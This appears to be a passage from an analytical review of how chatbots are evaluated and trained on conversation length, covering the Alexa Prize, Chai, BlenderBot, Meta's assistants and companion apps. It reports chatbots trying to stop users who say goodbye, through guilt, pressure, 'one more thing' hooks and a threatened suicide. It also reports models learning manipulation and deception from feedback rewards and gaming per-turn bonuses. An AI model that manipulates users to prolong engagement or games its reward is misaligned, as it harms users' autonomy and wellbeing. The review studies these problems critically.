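Two more of Alquist's tests tried to keep conversations going. In one, the average rating fell from 3.47 to 3.42 when the bot could present up to three pieces of trivia in a row instead of one. In the other, it fell from 3.55 to 3.51 when the bot suggested a related person or thing as material on the current one was running out, a change the team meant to prolong conversations. Differences this small could be chance, and Pichl and colleagues give no durations for these tests, so it isn't clear that either change lengthened conversations.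 Still, none of the three attempts to give people more to talk about raised ratings.

Athena's team had more success with a change to how Athena chose the next topic. *Athena 2.0* (Juraska, Bowden and colleagues, 2021) reports a 22-day test of this change. The new version used what the person had said instead of following a general rule, so someone who mentioned playing in a baseball league would soon hear about sports. Athena also remembered such details for the next conversation.

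| | General rule | Personalized choice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 614 | 1,066 |
| Average rating | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Average number of turns | 35.1 | 38.1 |

Ratings and length both rose by statistically significant amounts. Alquist's team had asked everyone the same extra questions, while Athena's had made the next topic more likely to interest the user. Users probably wanted the three additional turns. The added length was a by-product, and a team that tracked only length would also have made the right decision.

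Juraska and colleagues counted only conversations of at least six turns in which Athena had proposed a topic. If the new version changed which conversations met those conditions, the two groups were no longer strictly comparable. They don't report how many conversations each version had before this selection.

Athena's team used length as part of a score for ranking topics. For every conversation, they multiplied the number of utterances on a topic by the user's rating, then added up the results. This gives a topic some credit even when the user rated the conversation poorly: 26 utterances in a conversation rated 1 count for more than five in a conversation rated 5. Walker and colleagues also tried a version with the square root of the number of exchanges, which would reverse that example, and found that the order of topics changed little. The flaw may not have mattered much for Athena, but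 a system trained to maximize the first score would have more opportunity to raise it by prolonging conversations that users dislike.

### Longer conversations, but no grand prize

No team reached the goal in any of the five rounds. The winners' results in the finals come from Amazon's announcement for 2017, Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California Davis*, Emory University's *Emory team makes finals in Amazon's Alexa Prize for artificial intelligence* (2021), and Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize*.

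| Year | Winner | Average rating | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board | 3.17 | 10:22 |
| 2018 | Gunrock | 3.1 | 9:59 |
| 2020 | Emora | 3.81 | not given |
| 2021 | Alquist | 3.28 | 14:14 |

Alquist's conversations lasted almost four minutes longer than Sounding Board's, but its rating was only about a tenth of a star higher. Different people rated the two bots, so the comparison is rough. Results evidently depend on who the users are, since Alquist's team leader, Jakub Konrád, said that in earlier years the bot had done better with ordinary Alexa users than with the people who tested it in the finals.

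The fifth round ended in 2023 with a win for GauchoChat, from the University of California, Santa Barbara. By then Amazon's main measure of length was the 90th percentile, the duration that only one conversation in ten exceeds. Johnston and colleagues consider it a good indicator of how long a bot can hold the interest of someone who is determined to talk. It is a reasonable proxy for how long a judge in the final would talk, but it doesn't show how long most users stay. A bot could improve its score by keeping a tenth of its users longer, even if the rest left sooner than before.

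The fifth round was also the first in which bots could show pictures and text on devices with screens. Just before the final, the best weekly rating was 3.50, and the 90th percentile for conversation length was 9 minutes 8 seconds. For conversations on devices with screens, the best rating was 3.54 and the 90th percentile was 14 minutes 27 seconds. People with screens may differ from other users, and looking at pictures takes time, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 90th percentile was more than five minutes longer on devices with screens, while the best rating was almost the same.

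Something similar happened between rounds. By the final, the 90th percentile of conversation length had passed that of the fourth round, yet Johnston and colleagues report lower ratings across the board. They attribute this to the public having started to use chatbots built on large language models and now expecting more. If so, a conversation of the same length and quality could earn a lower rating than it would have two years earlier.

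Because some people rate more generously than others, Amazon also took users who had rated two bots and counted how many preferred each one. Comparing each person's longer and shorter conversations in the same way would test length better than any of the correlations, although a good mood may still make a person both talk longer and rate higher.

Amazon has since run a university competition on coding assistants, the Nova AI Challenge. Its *Call for Proposals* (2025) invited teams to the second year, which was to run until October 2026. Some teams build assistants that work on web applications over several turns, and others attack those assistants.

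## Chatbots trained on signals of continued conversation

Alana's team trained a ranking model on conversation length but tested it only on old transcripts. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research used continued conversation as a training signal and tested the approach with live users. The company's app lets people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures, and it had millions of daily users in 2023.

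Chai's researchers assume that people who find a chatbot captivating talk to it for longer and are more likely to come back. Their main measure, mean conversation length (MCL), is the average number of messages a user sends per session, which is nearly the same as XiaoIce's CPS. XiaoIce's designers used CPS to choose between components, while Chai used continuation to choose every reply.

### Sending the reply most likely to get an answer

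Chai's method starts by labeling each chatbot reply in logs of past conversations. A reply gets a 1 if the user went on to send at least K more messages, and a 0 if not. When K is 1, only the last reply in a conversation gets a 0. Chai collected 50 million labeled replies this way, without surveying users.

A small language model, the reward model, then learned to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. In live use, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N selection (here N = 4). The chatbot itself stayed the same. It was a version of the open model GPT-J that Chai had trained further on novels.

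In each A/B test, the team randomly chose which users got selected replies and compared mean conversation length (MCL) over at least twelve hours. With 12 million training examples, selection raised MCL by 51%. The largest gain in the body of the paper is 54%, compared with up to 70% in the abstract, and about 17 of those 54 points came from switching to another base chatbot. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%. Adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened them by 3%, so MCL depends on more than what the chatbot writes.

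A longer test followed new users for 30 days. The app has a button for requesting a different version of a reply, and Irvine and colleagues also used presses of this button as labels.

| What the reward model predicts | Change in MCL | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

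The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, though its size is uncertain. One likely reason for the gap is that a retry shows dissatisfaction with a specific reply, while people stop talking for many reasons, such as needing to sleep.

Continuation labels in general don't distinguish between good and bad reasons for ending a conversation. If the chatbot says "sleep well" and the user goes to bed, that reply gets a 0, as would an insult that drove the user away. A reward model that learned this pattern would give its highest score to whichever candidate reply made leaving hardest. Irvine and colleagues don't report whether their reward model did this.

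### What Chai's average leaves out

Of about 531,000 conversations on Chai on one day in October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations could shift the average from one test to the next, so the team excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from MCL.

That makes the average more stable, but it also means the average can fall when a conversation gets longer. Suppose nine conversations have 10 messages each and a tenth has 90, for an average of 18. If the tenth grows to 110 messages, it is excluded and the average falls to 10. The reported gains may therefore understate how much longer people talked. They also don't cover people who talked for hours, who are the most likely to be talking for longer than is good for them.

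Irvine and colleagues don't report whether selection made users more satisfied, although the app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. Training on these ratings had small effects on MCL, but the paper doesn't report whether ratings rose when conversations got longer. Ratings had little room to rise, since 84% were already four stars. The paper also doesn't measure wellbeing or analyze what the extra exchanges contained. Higher retention suggests that users wanted some of these exchanges, but it could also reflect dependence, as with XiaoIce.

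### The same bot with different signals

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained classifiers on 3.1 million messages that Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot had sent to the public. Each classifier predicted a different signal in the user's next message. The researchers then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and kept the one each classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and a language model checked each reply for unwelcome traits. The language model's judgments matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

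| Signal in the user's next message | Lead over usual replies (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| The user replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
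| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

The lead is the percentage of comparisons that the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost. Whether the user replied at all is the same signal as Chai's label with K = 1. Selecting for this signal produced more controversial replies than selecting for any other, and crowdworkers liked the selected replies no better than the usual ones. Selecting for joyful answers from users halved the share of controversial replies, and crowdworkers preferred the selected replies.

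Pang and colleagues conclude that signals based on conversation length tend to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages. With 200 replies per signal, the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% is a difference of 15 replies, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. The evidence for a rise in unfriendly replies is weaker, and selecting for answers of at least 20 words didn't increase controversy. There is much stronger evidence of a difference between signals, since selecting for any answer produced 49 controversial replies and selecting for a joyful answer produced 17. A team that wants to train on users' reactions can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing a different reaction, such as a joyful answer.

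Pang and colleagues suggest that the controversial replies may provoke people into answering again. This is a guess, because no users talked to the new versions. The crowdworkers judged single replies to old conversations, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have kept talking longer.

The team also tried to train on the number of messages the user would still send, which is closer to dialogue length than whether there was a next message. They gave up because the classifier was right only 59% of the time. It is apparently hard to predict from one reply how much conversation is left. Chai similarly found that K = 2 worked better than K = 1, but that looking further ahead didn't help.

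Selection also made BlenderBot ask more often for information unrelated to the conversation. The share of such replies rose from 3% to 8% with three of the four signals that required an answer of at least five words. Pang and colleagues think the chatbot may have been asking slightly irrelevant questions to keep the user engaged. Of the chatbot studies covered here, this one comes closest to measuring padding. One of the three signals was joy, so a designer who switches from length to joy may get a friendlier chatbot that still asks irrelevant questions.

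### Earlier bots that learned to keep talking

Researchers had noticed chatbots' habit of asking questions years before. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) trained a chatbot by having two copies of it talk to each other. They rewarded replies that were easy to answer, added something new and fitted what had come before. They used length to judge the result, but did not reward it. The trained chatbot's simulated conversations averaged 4.48 turns, compared with 2.68 for a standard model and 3.40 for the model from which training began.

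The trained chatbot tended to end its replies with a question. When asked their age, both models said they were 16, but the trained one added, "why are you asking?" Human judges preferred the trained model's conversations in 72% of cases and the earlier model's in 12%. They saw hardly any difference between single replies, so the benefit apparently came from how the conversation developed.

The length figures are not fully independent of the reward. A simulated conversation ended when an agent gave a dull reply such as "I don't know" or nearly repeated itself, and the reward discouraged both. Longer conversations are therefore mainly evidence that training worked as intended. Unlike a human user, neither agent could get bored and leave. In one conversation, the two agents kept asking each other's name and age in a loop. Each agent rotated through three different lines, so neither repeated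 itself from one turn to the next, and the loop could have counted as a long conversation. Li and colleagues kept test conversations under eight turns to limit the effect of such loops.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected about 14,000 pairs of messages from people chatting with more than 40 bots, then trained new bots on rewards calculated from those conversations. Conversation length was one of seven rewards. The others included the user's mood, laughter, the number of words the user wrote and whether the bot asked a question.

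One version with no constraint on its language learned to ask a question in every turn and to make every message as long as the system allowed. Much of its output was nonsense, such as "where did you say to me?" This apparent padding can't be attributed to the length reward, because the bot was also rewarded directly for question words and question marks. Another version was penalized for moving away from the language of the original model, the same kind of protection that Laidlaw and colleagues analyzed. It wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite.

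Jaques and colleagues also trained bots on one reward at a time, all with this penalty, and paid people to rate them. On a scale with a maximum of 35, the bot trained on conversation length scored 13.57, the one trained on questions 14.71 and the one trained on the user's mood 15.40. The margins of error overlap, so the order could be due to chance, but the scores give no reason to prefer length as a reward. The paper also doesn't clearly show that the length-trained bot held longer conversations.

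One difficulty is deciding which replies deserve credit for a long conversation. Jaques and colleagues gave more credit to replies closer to the end. With the discount of .5 listed among their training settings, the ninth reply in a ten-reply conversation earns 5 points and the first earns .02. Chai instead marked the final replies as failures. Both rules are guesses about why a conversation lasted, and a bot trained on one could learn to produce the replies that the other discourages.

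### Hearts, goodbyes and return visits

A reward can change how conversations end without measuring their length. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers trained the company's general assistant, Meta AI, partly to earn the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Users attach one to only about one message in a thousand, but those who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The researchers combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions with live users.

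| Weight on hearts | Increase in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the assistant learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. In one example, the assistant replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

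This is premature closing, a failure expected of a system penalized for every turn, but here it came from a reward for making people happy. Han and colleagues don't report whether conversations got shorter. Fewer follow-up questions may have been an improvement for some users, since Han and colleagues' count included stock endings such as "How can I help you further?"

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, the closest recent counterpart to Chai. Meta released eight versions of the underlying model between August 2024 and April 2025, with the explicit aim of increasing engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. Predictions of whether the user would continue within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs up helped to select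 training examples. The team also explored using such signals in reinforcement learning, but found them noisy.

Each version went through a seven-day A/B test against the previous one. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. Breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters, rose by up to 8.8%. Depth, which is how much the people who used the characters did so, rose by up to 19.4%. Nie and colleagues don't say whether depth counts messages, minutes or something else, so the gains don't show that sessions got longer.

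The twelfth version, the one that failed, shows over-optimization in a live product. The reward model for user conversations favored its replies over the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%, yet depth fell by 2.9%. The characters also used far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This helps guard against a reward model that no longer tracks engagement, but it can't detect when engagement stops matching what users want, because the team uses engagement as its standard.

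Nie and colleagues inspected the characters' behavior in some detail. Over 15 versions, including seven from before the launch, the characters became more positive and less preachy and refused fewer harmless requests, while their replies stayed about the same length. Users probably welcomed most of these changes. But the main characteristics the team tracked don't include how often a character ends with a question or how it responds when someone wants to leave, so they could have missed padding of that kind.

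Some developers now aim for return visits instead. *SAGE* (2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrote the instructions for Ash, a mental health chatbot, and kept the version that brought the most users back the next day. Seven of eight rounds produced an improvement. The winning versions' gains add up to 29.4%, but selecting versions for their high scores exaggerates their advantage. Next-day retention across the whole product rose by 13.7%. Rewarding return visits does not directly encourage longer sessions, but return visits are still an ambiguous measure for a mental health chatbot, since a person may come back because yesterday's conversation helped or because they feel no better.

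### Padding without a user, and users without a test

The clearest example of a model adding turns for reward comes from research on video rather than conversation. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about long videos by examining them over several turns. Its developers added a small bonus for every extra turn. The number of turns rose at first, but then training collapsed and the system's reasoning became meaningless statements, so they dropped the bonus.

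A chatbot that produced such nonsense would soon lose its users and therefore its reward, so users' freedom to leave limits how crude padding can become. But training on real users' behavior could well favor turns that hold people's attention without doing them any good, because these turns, unlike crude padding, keep users talking.

Evidence that training chatbots to prolong conversations leads them to manipulate users remains indirect. *CogManip* (2026) instructed language models to pursue goals such as sustaining the dialogue or making the user more dependent, which substantially changed the manipulative strategies DeepSeek-V3.2 used, but it did not train the models with rewards for those goals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulation and deception, but they were rewarded for approval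 rather than for longer conversations.

In the chat logs of vulnerable users studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, conversations tended to run longer after romantic messages, false claims of sentience, and messages in which the chatbot attributed great significance to something. A reward model trained to predict the remaining length of a conversation could learn to score such messages highly. It could do so even if they had no effect on length, because training on logs teaches it only which messages come before long conversations.

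## Companion apps when the user says goodbye

Chat logs rarely show whether a user wanted the next turn. A goodbye is an exception, because the user has just said they want to stop. If the chatbot then delays the exit, the conversation gets longer with no sign that the user wants it to. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this moment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, which looks at companion apps that offer friendship or romance with an AI character.

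The researchers first checked how many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the window. They searched conversations for 60 farewell phrases, including "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two companions built on large language models. Among very long conversations, the share could exceed 50%, partly because longer conversations have more places for such a phrase to appear. People who have talked for an hour may also feel obliged to say goodbye. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas calls a farewell "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app". A company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that signal.

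### Replies to 1,200 farewells

The paper's abstract describes an audit of 1,200 real farewells, but no human users took part. GPT-4o played the user in conversations with six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies per app, and two of them sorted the replies by hand, with very high agreement. They found six ways of trying to hold the user, listed here with their shares of all such replies:

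- Premature exit (34%): the reply suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect (21%): the chatbot implies that being left will hurt it.
- Pressure to respond (20%): the reply presses the user with questions.
- Fear of missing out (16%): the reply hints at something the user will miss by leaving.
- Restraint (13%): the character grabs the user or refuses permission to go.
- Ignoring the farewell (3%): the chatbot carries on as if the user had not said goodbye.

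The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which leaves out Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%. Some press reports, such as Madhyamam's *AI companion apps use emotional manipulation to keep users engaged*, give 43%, which the current version of the paper no longer supports.

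The audit would count some harmless replies as manipulation. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" to someone who gets up after four exchanges. But even without the premature-exit category, about a quarter of the five other apps' replies to a goodbye would still count as attempts to keep the user from leaving.

### One more thing before you go

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they built on GPT-4. Participants then had to send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five replies taken from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

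The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people each read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
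| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It added about 80 seconds and three to four messages. The paper's headline figure, that manipulation increased engagement up to 14-fold, refers to the number of messages after this reply. The factor is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing.

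Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the farewell is weaker evidence of a wish to stop than it would be in ordinary use. Still, most people who got a neutral goodbye left almost at once, which suggests they had no great desire to go on. Participants didn't know they would get a small bonus for each extra minute, so money can't explain why the others stayed.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

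To test whether people stayed because they were enjoying themselves, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt right after Jessie's reply, with three questions each on enjoyment, curiosity, anger and guilt. They then checked statistically whether each reply changed a feeling and whether that feeling predicted staying.

Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra conversation. Curiosity helped explain the extra time, messages and words after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after each of the five replies, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people writing a quick protest and then leaving.

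A further experiment with 1,160 people compared only the neutral goodbye and the manipulative "one more thing", after either five or 15 minutes of chat. The manipulative reply was about equally effective after both, so it didn't depend on a long acquaintance. After the longer chat, enjoyment was 57 points out of 100 with the manipulative reply and 58 with the neutral one, while curiosity was 68 compared with 52. The enjoyment ratings measured how much fun people expected from continuing, so they show that people didn't stay because they expected more pleasure, but not how satisfied they were afterwards.

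Curiosity also explains less of the effect than the paper's summary suggests. In this experiment, the rise in curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages. That is less than a tenth of the reply's total effect, if that effect was about the same as in the first experiment. The questions may have measured curiosity badly, especially since participants answered them from memory after the extra conversation. The wording of the reply may also matter. Someone who hears that there is one more thing has to send another message to find out what it is, so the reply almost automatically delays the goodbye by an exchange.

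The conversations also suggest that some people stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of them, 50 for each manipulative reply, all from people who wrote at least once more after it. Three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% answered politely, 31% were curious and 15% objected. After "one more thing", everyone was curious. When Jessie grabbed them by the arm, a third reacted negatively, but 44% were still polite, and one offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

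Politeness evidently keeps some users talking after they want to stop, as in Adam Mastroianni's study of conversations between people. A designer who measures engagement by counting turns would include a user's second and third goodbyes.

Some users notice the manipulation. In a later summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity leads to less engagement when users perceive an intent to manipulate them.

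### Longer stays and the wish to quit

The ratings of the imaginary app show that a company relying on conversation length can badly misjudge its own interests. Restraint produced the second-longest stays and the strongest intention to quit. Emotional neglect kept people only 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye but raised the intention to quit by 24 points. Both also made people much more likely to say they would warn others about the app. After the first experiment, one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive".

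A company that tracked how many users quit could therefore discover that begging and grabbing are bad for business. But it would not find the same reason to drop "one more thing", which kept people longest and did not significantly change their intention to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Averaging dialogue length over several months, as XiaoIce's designers did, would probably miss the problem too, because people barely mind this tactic.

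These ratings measure only intentions. Participants read a two-line exchange with a company they had never heard of. People attached to a companion may react quite differently, either forgiving a plea to stay or finding it harder to refuse. The experiment also tested each reply only once, while a regular user could face the same tactic every evening.

### Companions that users already love

Studies from 2026 describe longer relationships. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews with young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants said their companions repeatedly ended their turns with a question. One man told his companion he felt down, and after it comforted him, he said the comfort had helped. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to describe how he felt now and added that it had "all the time for you". Another participant's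 companion let him leave for school without protest, but said it wanted to hear about his day that evening.

The second man's companion added no turns after the goodbye. If the remark had any effect, it would appear as another session that evening, so an audit of farewells would also have to look at return visits. He may also have been happy to be asked.

IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* gives more details of this University of Washington study, which had 16 participants. In one case, a companion threatened suicide after the user suggested ending the relationship. The article also describes a study led by Carnegie Mellon that used 2,782 Reddit posts and 16 interviews with people who struggled to disengage. The researchers argue that the qualities that make these relationships rewarding can also make them hard to leave. If so, the same qualities may produce both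 wanted and unwanted turns, and a designer can't simply remove the unwanted ones and keep the rest.

Neither study can show how common such behavior is, because both looked for people in intense relationships or in difficulty. Standardized tests can measure this better. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companions, includes a scenario in which the user wants to leave. In one published dialogue, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite immediately hands over a receipt the user has asked for and does nothing to stop the user from leaving, so a current model can evidently play a role and still let the user leave.

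### Where the replies come from

The audit recorded what the apps replied but not how their developers had made them, so it can't establish whether companies trained the apps to maximize session length and the apps learned to stall as a result. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open, and several other explanations are also plausible.

Language models learn from human conversations and fiction, in which people linger over goodbyes and lovers beg each other to stay. The reply in which the character grabs the user's arm puts the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play. A model could have learned to write this from such text without being rewarded for longer conversations. The character's description may also matter. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and one written as a jealous boyfriend will object when the user leaves.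 Or a developer may have told the chatbot to delay departures. The companies have a financial motive to do this, but that doesn't show that any of them did.

Chai is weak evidence against the idea that training for longer conversations is to blame. The company had published a method for choosing replies by whether users would continue, yet of the five apps that tried to keep users from leaving, Chai did so at the lowest rate. The evidence is weak because the company may have changed its method by the time of the audit. XiaoIce also held on to a user who had said good night, although its designers never trained it directly on session length.

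Flourish shows that an app can avoid these replies altogether. But it differs from the others in its purpose, its business model and probably its instructions, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. A better test would be to train two copies of one model with the same character, reward only one copy for long sessions, and send both the same farewells.

The cause matters to a developer, because rewriting a character's description won't fix a bad reward, but it matters less to the user. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites a definition of dark patterns as designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended this.

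### Rules on leaving and on taking breaks

Lawmakers have mostly taken the same view and regulated what the chatbot does. The table compares China's *Interim Measures* on humanlike AI services (2026), LegiScan's *CA SB243*, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546*.

| Law | Reminder | Conduct when the user wants to leave |
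|---|---|---|
| China, in force since July 15, 2026 | All users, each time continuous use exceeds two hours: watch the time | The service must stop promptly and may not hinder the exit by continuing the interaction |
| California, in force | Known minors, at least every three hours: take a break, and this is not a human | No specific rule |
| Washington, from January 1, 2027 | All users every three hours, minors every hour: this is not a human | For minors, no simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment |
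| Oregon, from January 1, 2027 | Minors, at least every three hours: take a break | For minors, no unsolicited simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, and no other attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy |

These laws base their reminders on time and their exit rules on conduct, not on the number of turns. Washington's hourly notice is the most frequent, but it only discloses to minors that they are talking to a machine. A separate clause forbids statements designed to discourage them from taking breaks.

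Time limits are too long to catch an app that stalls a user who says goodbye, because the most effective reply in the experiment added less than a minute and a half. They are aimed at people who talk for hours, but even those people can ignore a reminder, whereas XiaoIce's 30-minute timeout ended the session. The Chinese and Washington texts also don't define how long a pause must be to interrupt continuous use, so someone who chats for 110 minutes before dinner and 110 minutes after it might never see China's reminder.

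Rules on how companion apps behave apply directly to goodbyes, but those in Washington and Oregon mainly cover replies that users already dislike. They forbid an app from telling a teenager that the companion will be lonely. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" neither simulates distress nor asks for sympathy, so Oregon may well allow it. Washington also bans manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, and that ban might cover this reply. The Chinese rule is broader because it also protects adults and forbids delaying the exit by any kind of continued interaction. Users can ask to leave by typing a keyword, among other ways, but it is unclear from the text whether an ordinary "I'm heading off now" is enough.

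Two of the laws also address a service's aims. Oregon bars companions from giving minors rewards or affirmations meant to maximize the time they spend, but this covers rewards given to the user, not the reward used in training. China forbids providers from making addiction or dependence a goal of the service. A company that trains its chatbot for long sessions could answer that its goal is only engagement, and the regulator would then need evidence of how users are affected. The rules require larger providers to assess their services' safety, including how long people use them, but hours of use alone won't show how much of that time came after a user tried to leave.

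## One chatbot, two kinds of question: setting the length by experiment

In most of the evidence so far, users decided how long to talk, and even Alquist's extra opening questions didn't make conversations longer. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, Shih-Hong Huang and colleagues (2024) instead fixed the length in advance. They built two GPT-4 chatbots for the messaging app Slack. One answered immediately, while the other first asked three, five or seven follow-up questions, one at a time, so its answer came in the fourth, sixth or eighth exchange.

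The prompts came from the online forum AskReddit. Earlier raters had judged 20 of them to be among the most suited to conversation, such as what to do when you feel lost in life, and another 20 to be among the least suited, such as a request for a gumbo recipe. Each of the 24 participants, mostly students, put three assigned prompts to each chatbot. Eight participants got three follow-up questions, eight got five and eight got seven. In a pilot, ten or more follow-up questions had tired people and pushed sessions past an hour and a half.

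Participants rated their satisfaction and the helpfulness of the answer from 1 to 5. Nine crowdworkers per conversation later read the transcript and rated helpfulness too.

| Average rating | Immediate answer | 3 questions | 5 questions | 7 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, conversational prompts | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Satisfaction, other prompts | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
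| Helpfulness, conversational prompts | 3.57 | 3.44 | 3.86 | 4.25 |
| Helpfulness, other prompts | 4.39 | 4.07 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
| Crowdworkers' helpfulness, conversational prompts | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.08 | 3.89 |
| Crowdworkers' helpfulness, other prompts | 4.09 | 3.91 | 4.08 | 3.97 |

The only statistically significant difference in the satisfaction ratings is the rise from 3.64 to 4.33 (p = .041). For conversational prompts, asking three or five questions did not raise satisfaction. For the other prompts, an immediate answer scored slightly higher than any number of questions.

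The crowdworkers saw little difference in quality between short and long conversations. With conversational prompts, they rated the seven-question version least helpful and most repetitive, although participants had liked it best. Perhaps people enjoy answering questions about themselves more than strangers enjoy reading the answers. But even the participants leaned toward saying seven questions were too many for these prompts.

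### A weak case for a changing sign

Seven questions raised satisfaction by 0.69 points for conversational prompts and lowered it by 0.19 for the others. We would expect this pattern if whether the questions help or hurt depends on what the user asks. But the 0.19-point drop could easily be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two effects differ.

The rise could also be chance. The satisfaction and helpfulness ratings allow 24 comparisons between pairs of conditions. At the usual threshold, about one should look significant even if length has no effect, and exactly one did. That comparison is between 12 conversations, from at most eight people, and 44 from all the participants, so a few generous raters in the seven-question group could have produced the difference.

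The participants' overall preferences suggest that the results depend on who was in each group. On a scale from 1 (preferred the chatbot that asked questions) to 5 (preferred the one that answered directly), the average was 1.75 in the group asked three questions, 2.5 with five and 2.25 with seven. The three-question group preferred the questioning chatbot most clearly, but also gave it the lowest satisfaction scores for both kinds of prompt. The eight people in that group may simply have given low ratings to everything.

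Participants also had no personal stake in the prompts. Someone who feels lost in life may have more patience for questions than a student who has to ask about it, and someone in the middle of cooking may have less. Several participants said their preference would depend on how rushed they were. The study therefore gives some evidence that longer conversations help with certain prompts, but very little that they hurt with the rest.

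### More exchanges or more information

A chatbot that has asked seven questions also has more information to use in its answer. One participant asked whether the wild housing market would last another four years. By the eighth exchange, the participant had told the chatbot that they were a student who rented and hoped to invest in about five years, perhaps in New York. The chatbot still gave no forecast, and neither did the one that answered another participant immediately, but it could suggest that the student spend those years learning about real estate.

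The prompts rated most suited to conversation include a request for a vacuum cleaner recommendation and a problem with a sound system. People ask these questions to get practical help, and a good answer depends on their home or equipment, so the extra turns are necessary. The study may therefore reveal little about turns that people want for their own sake.

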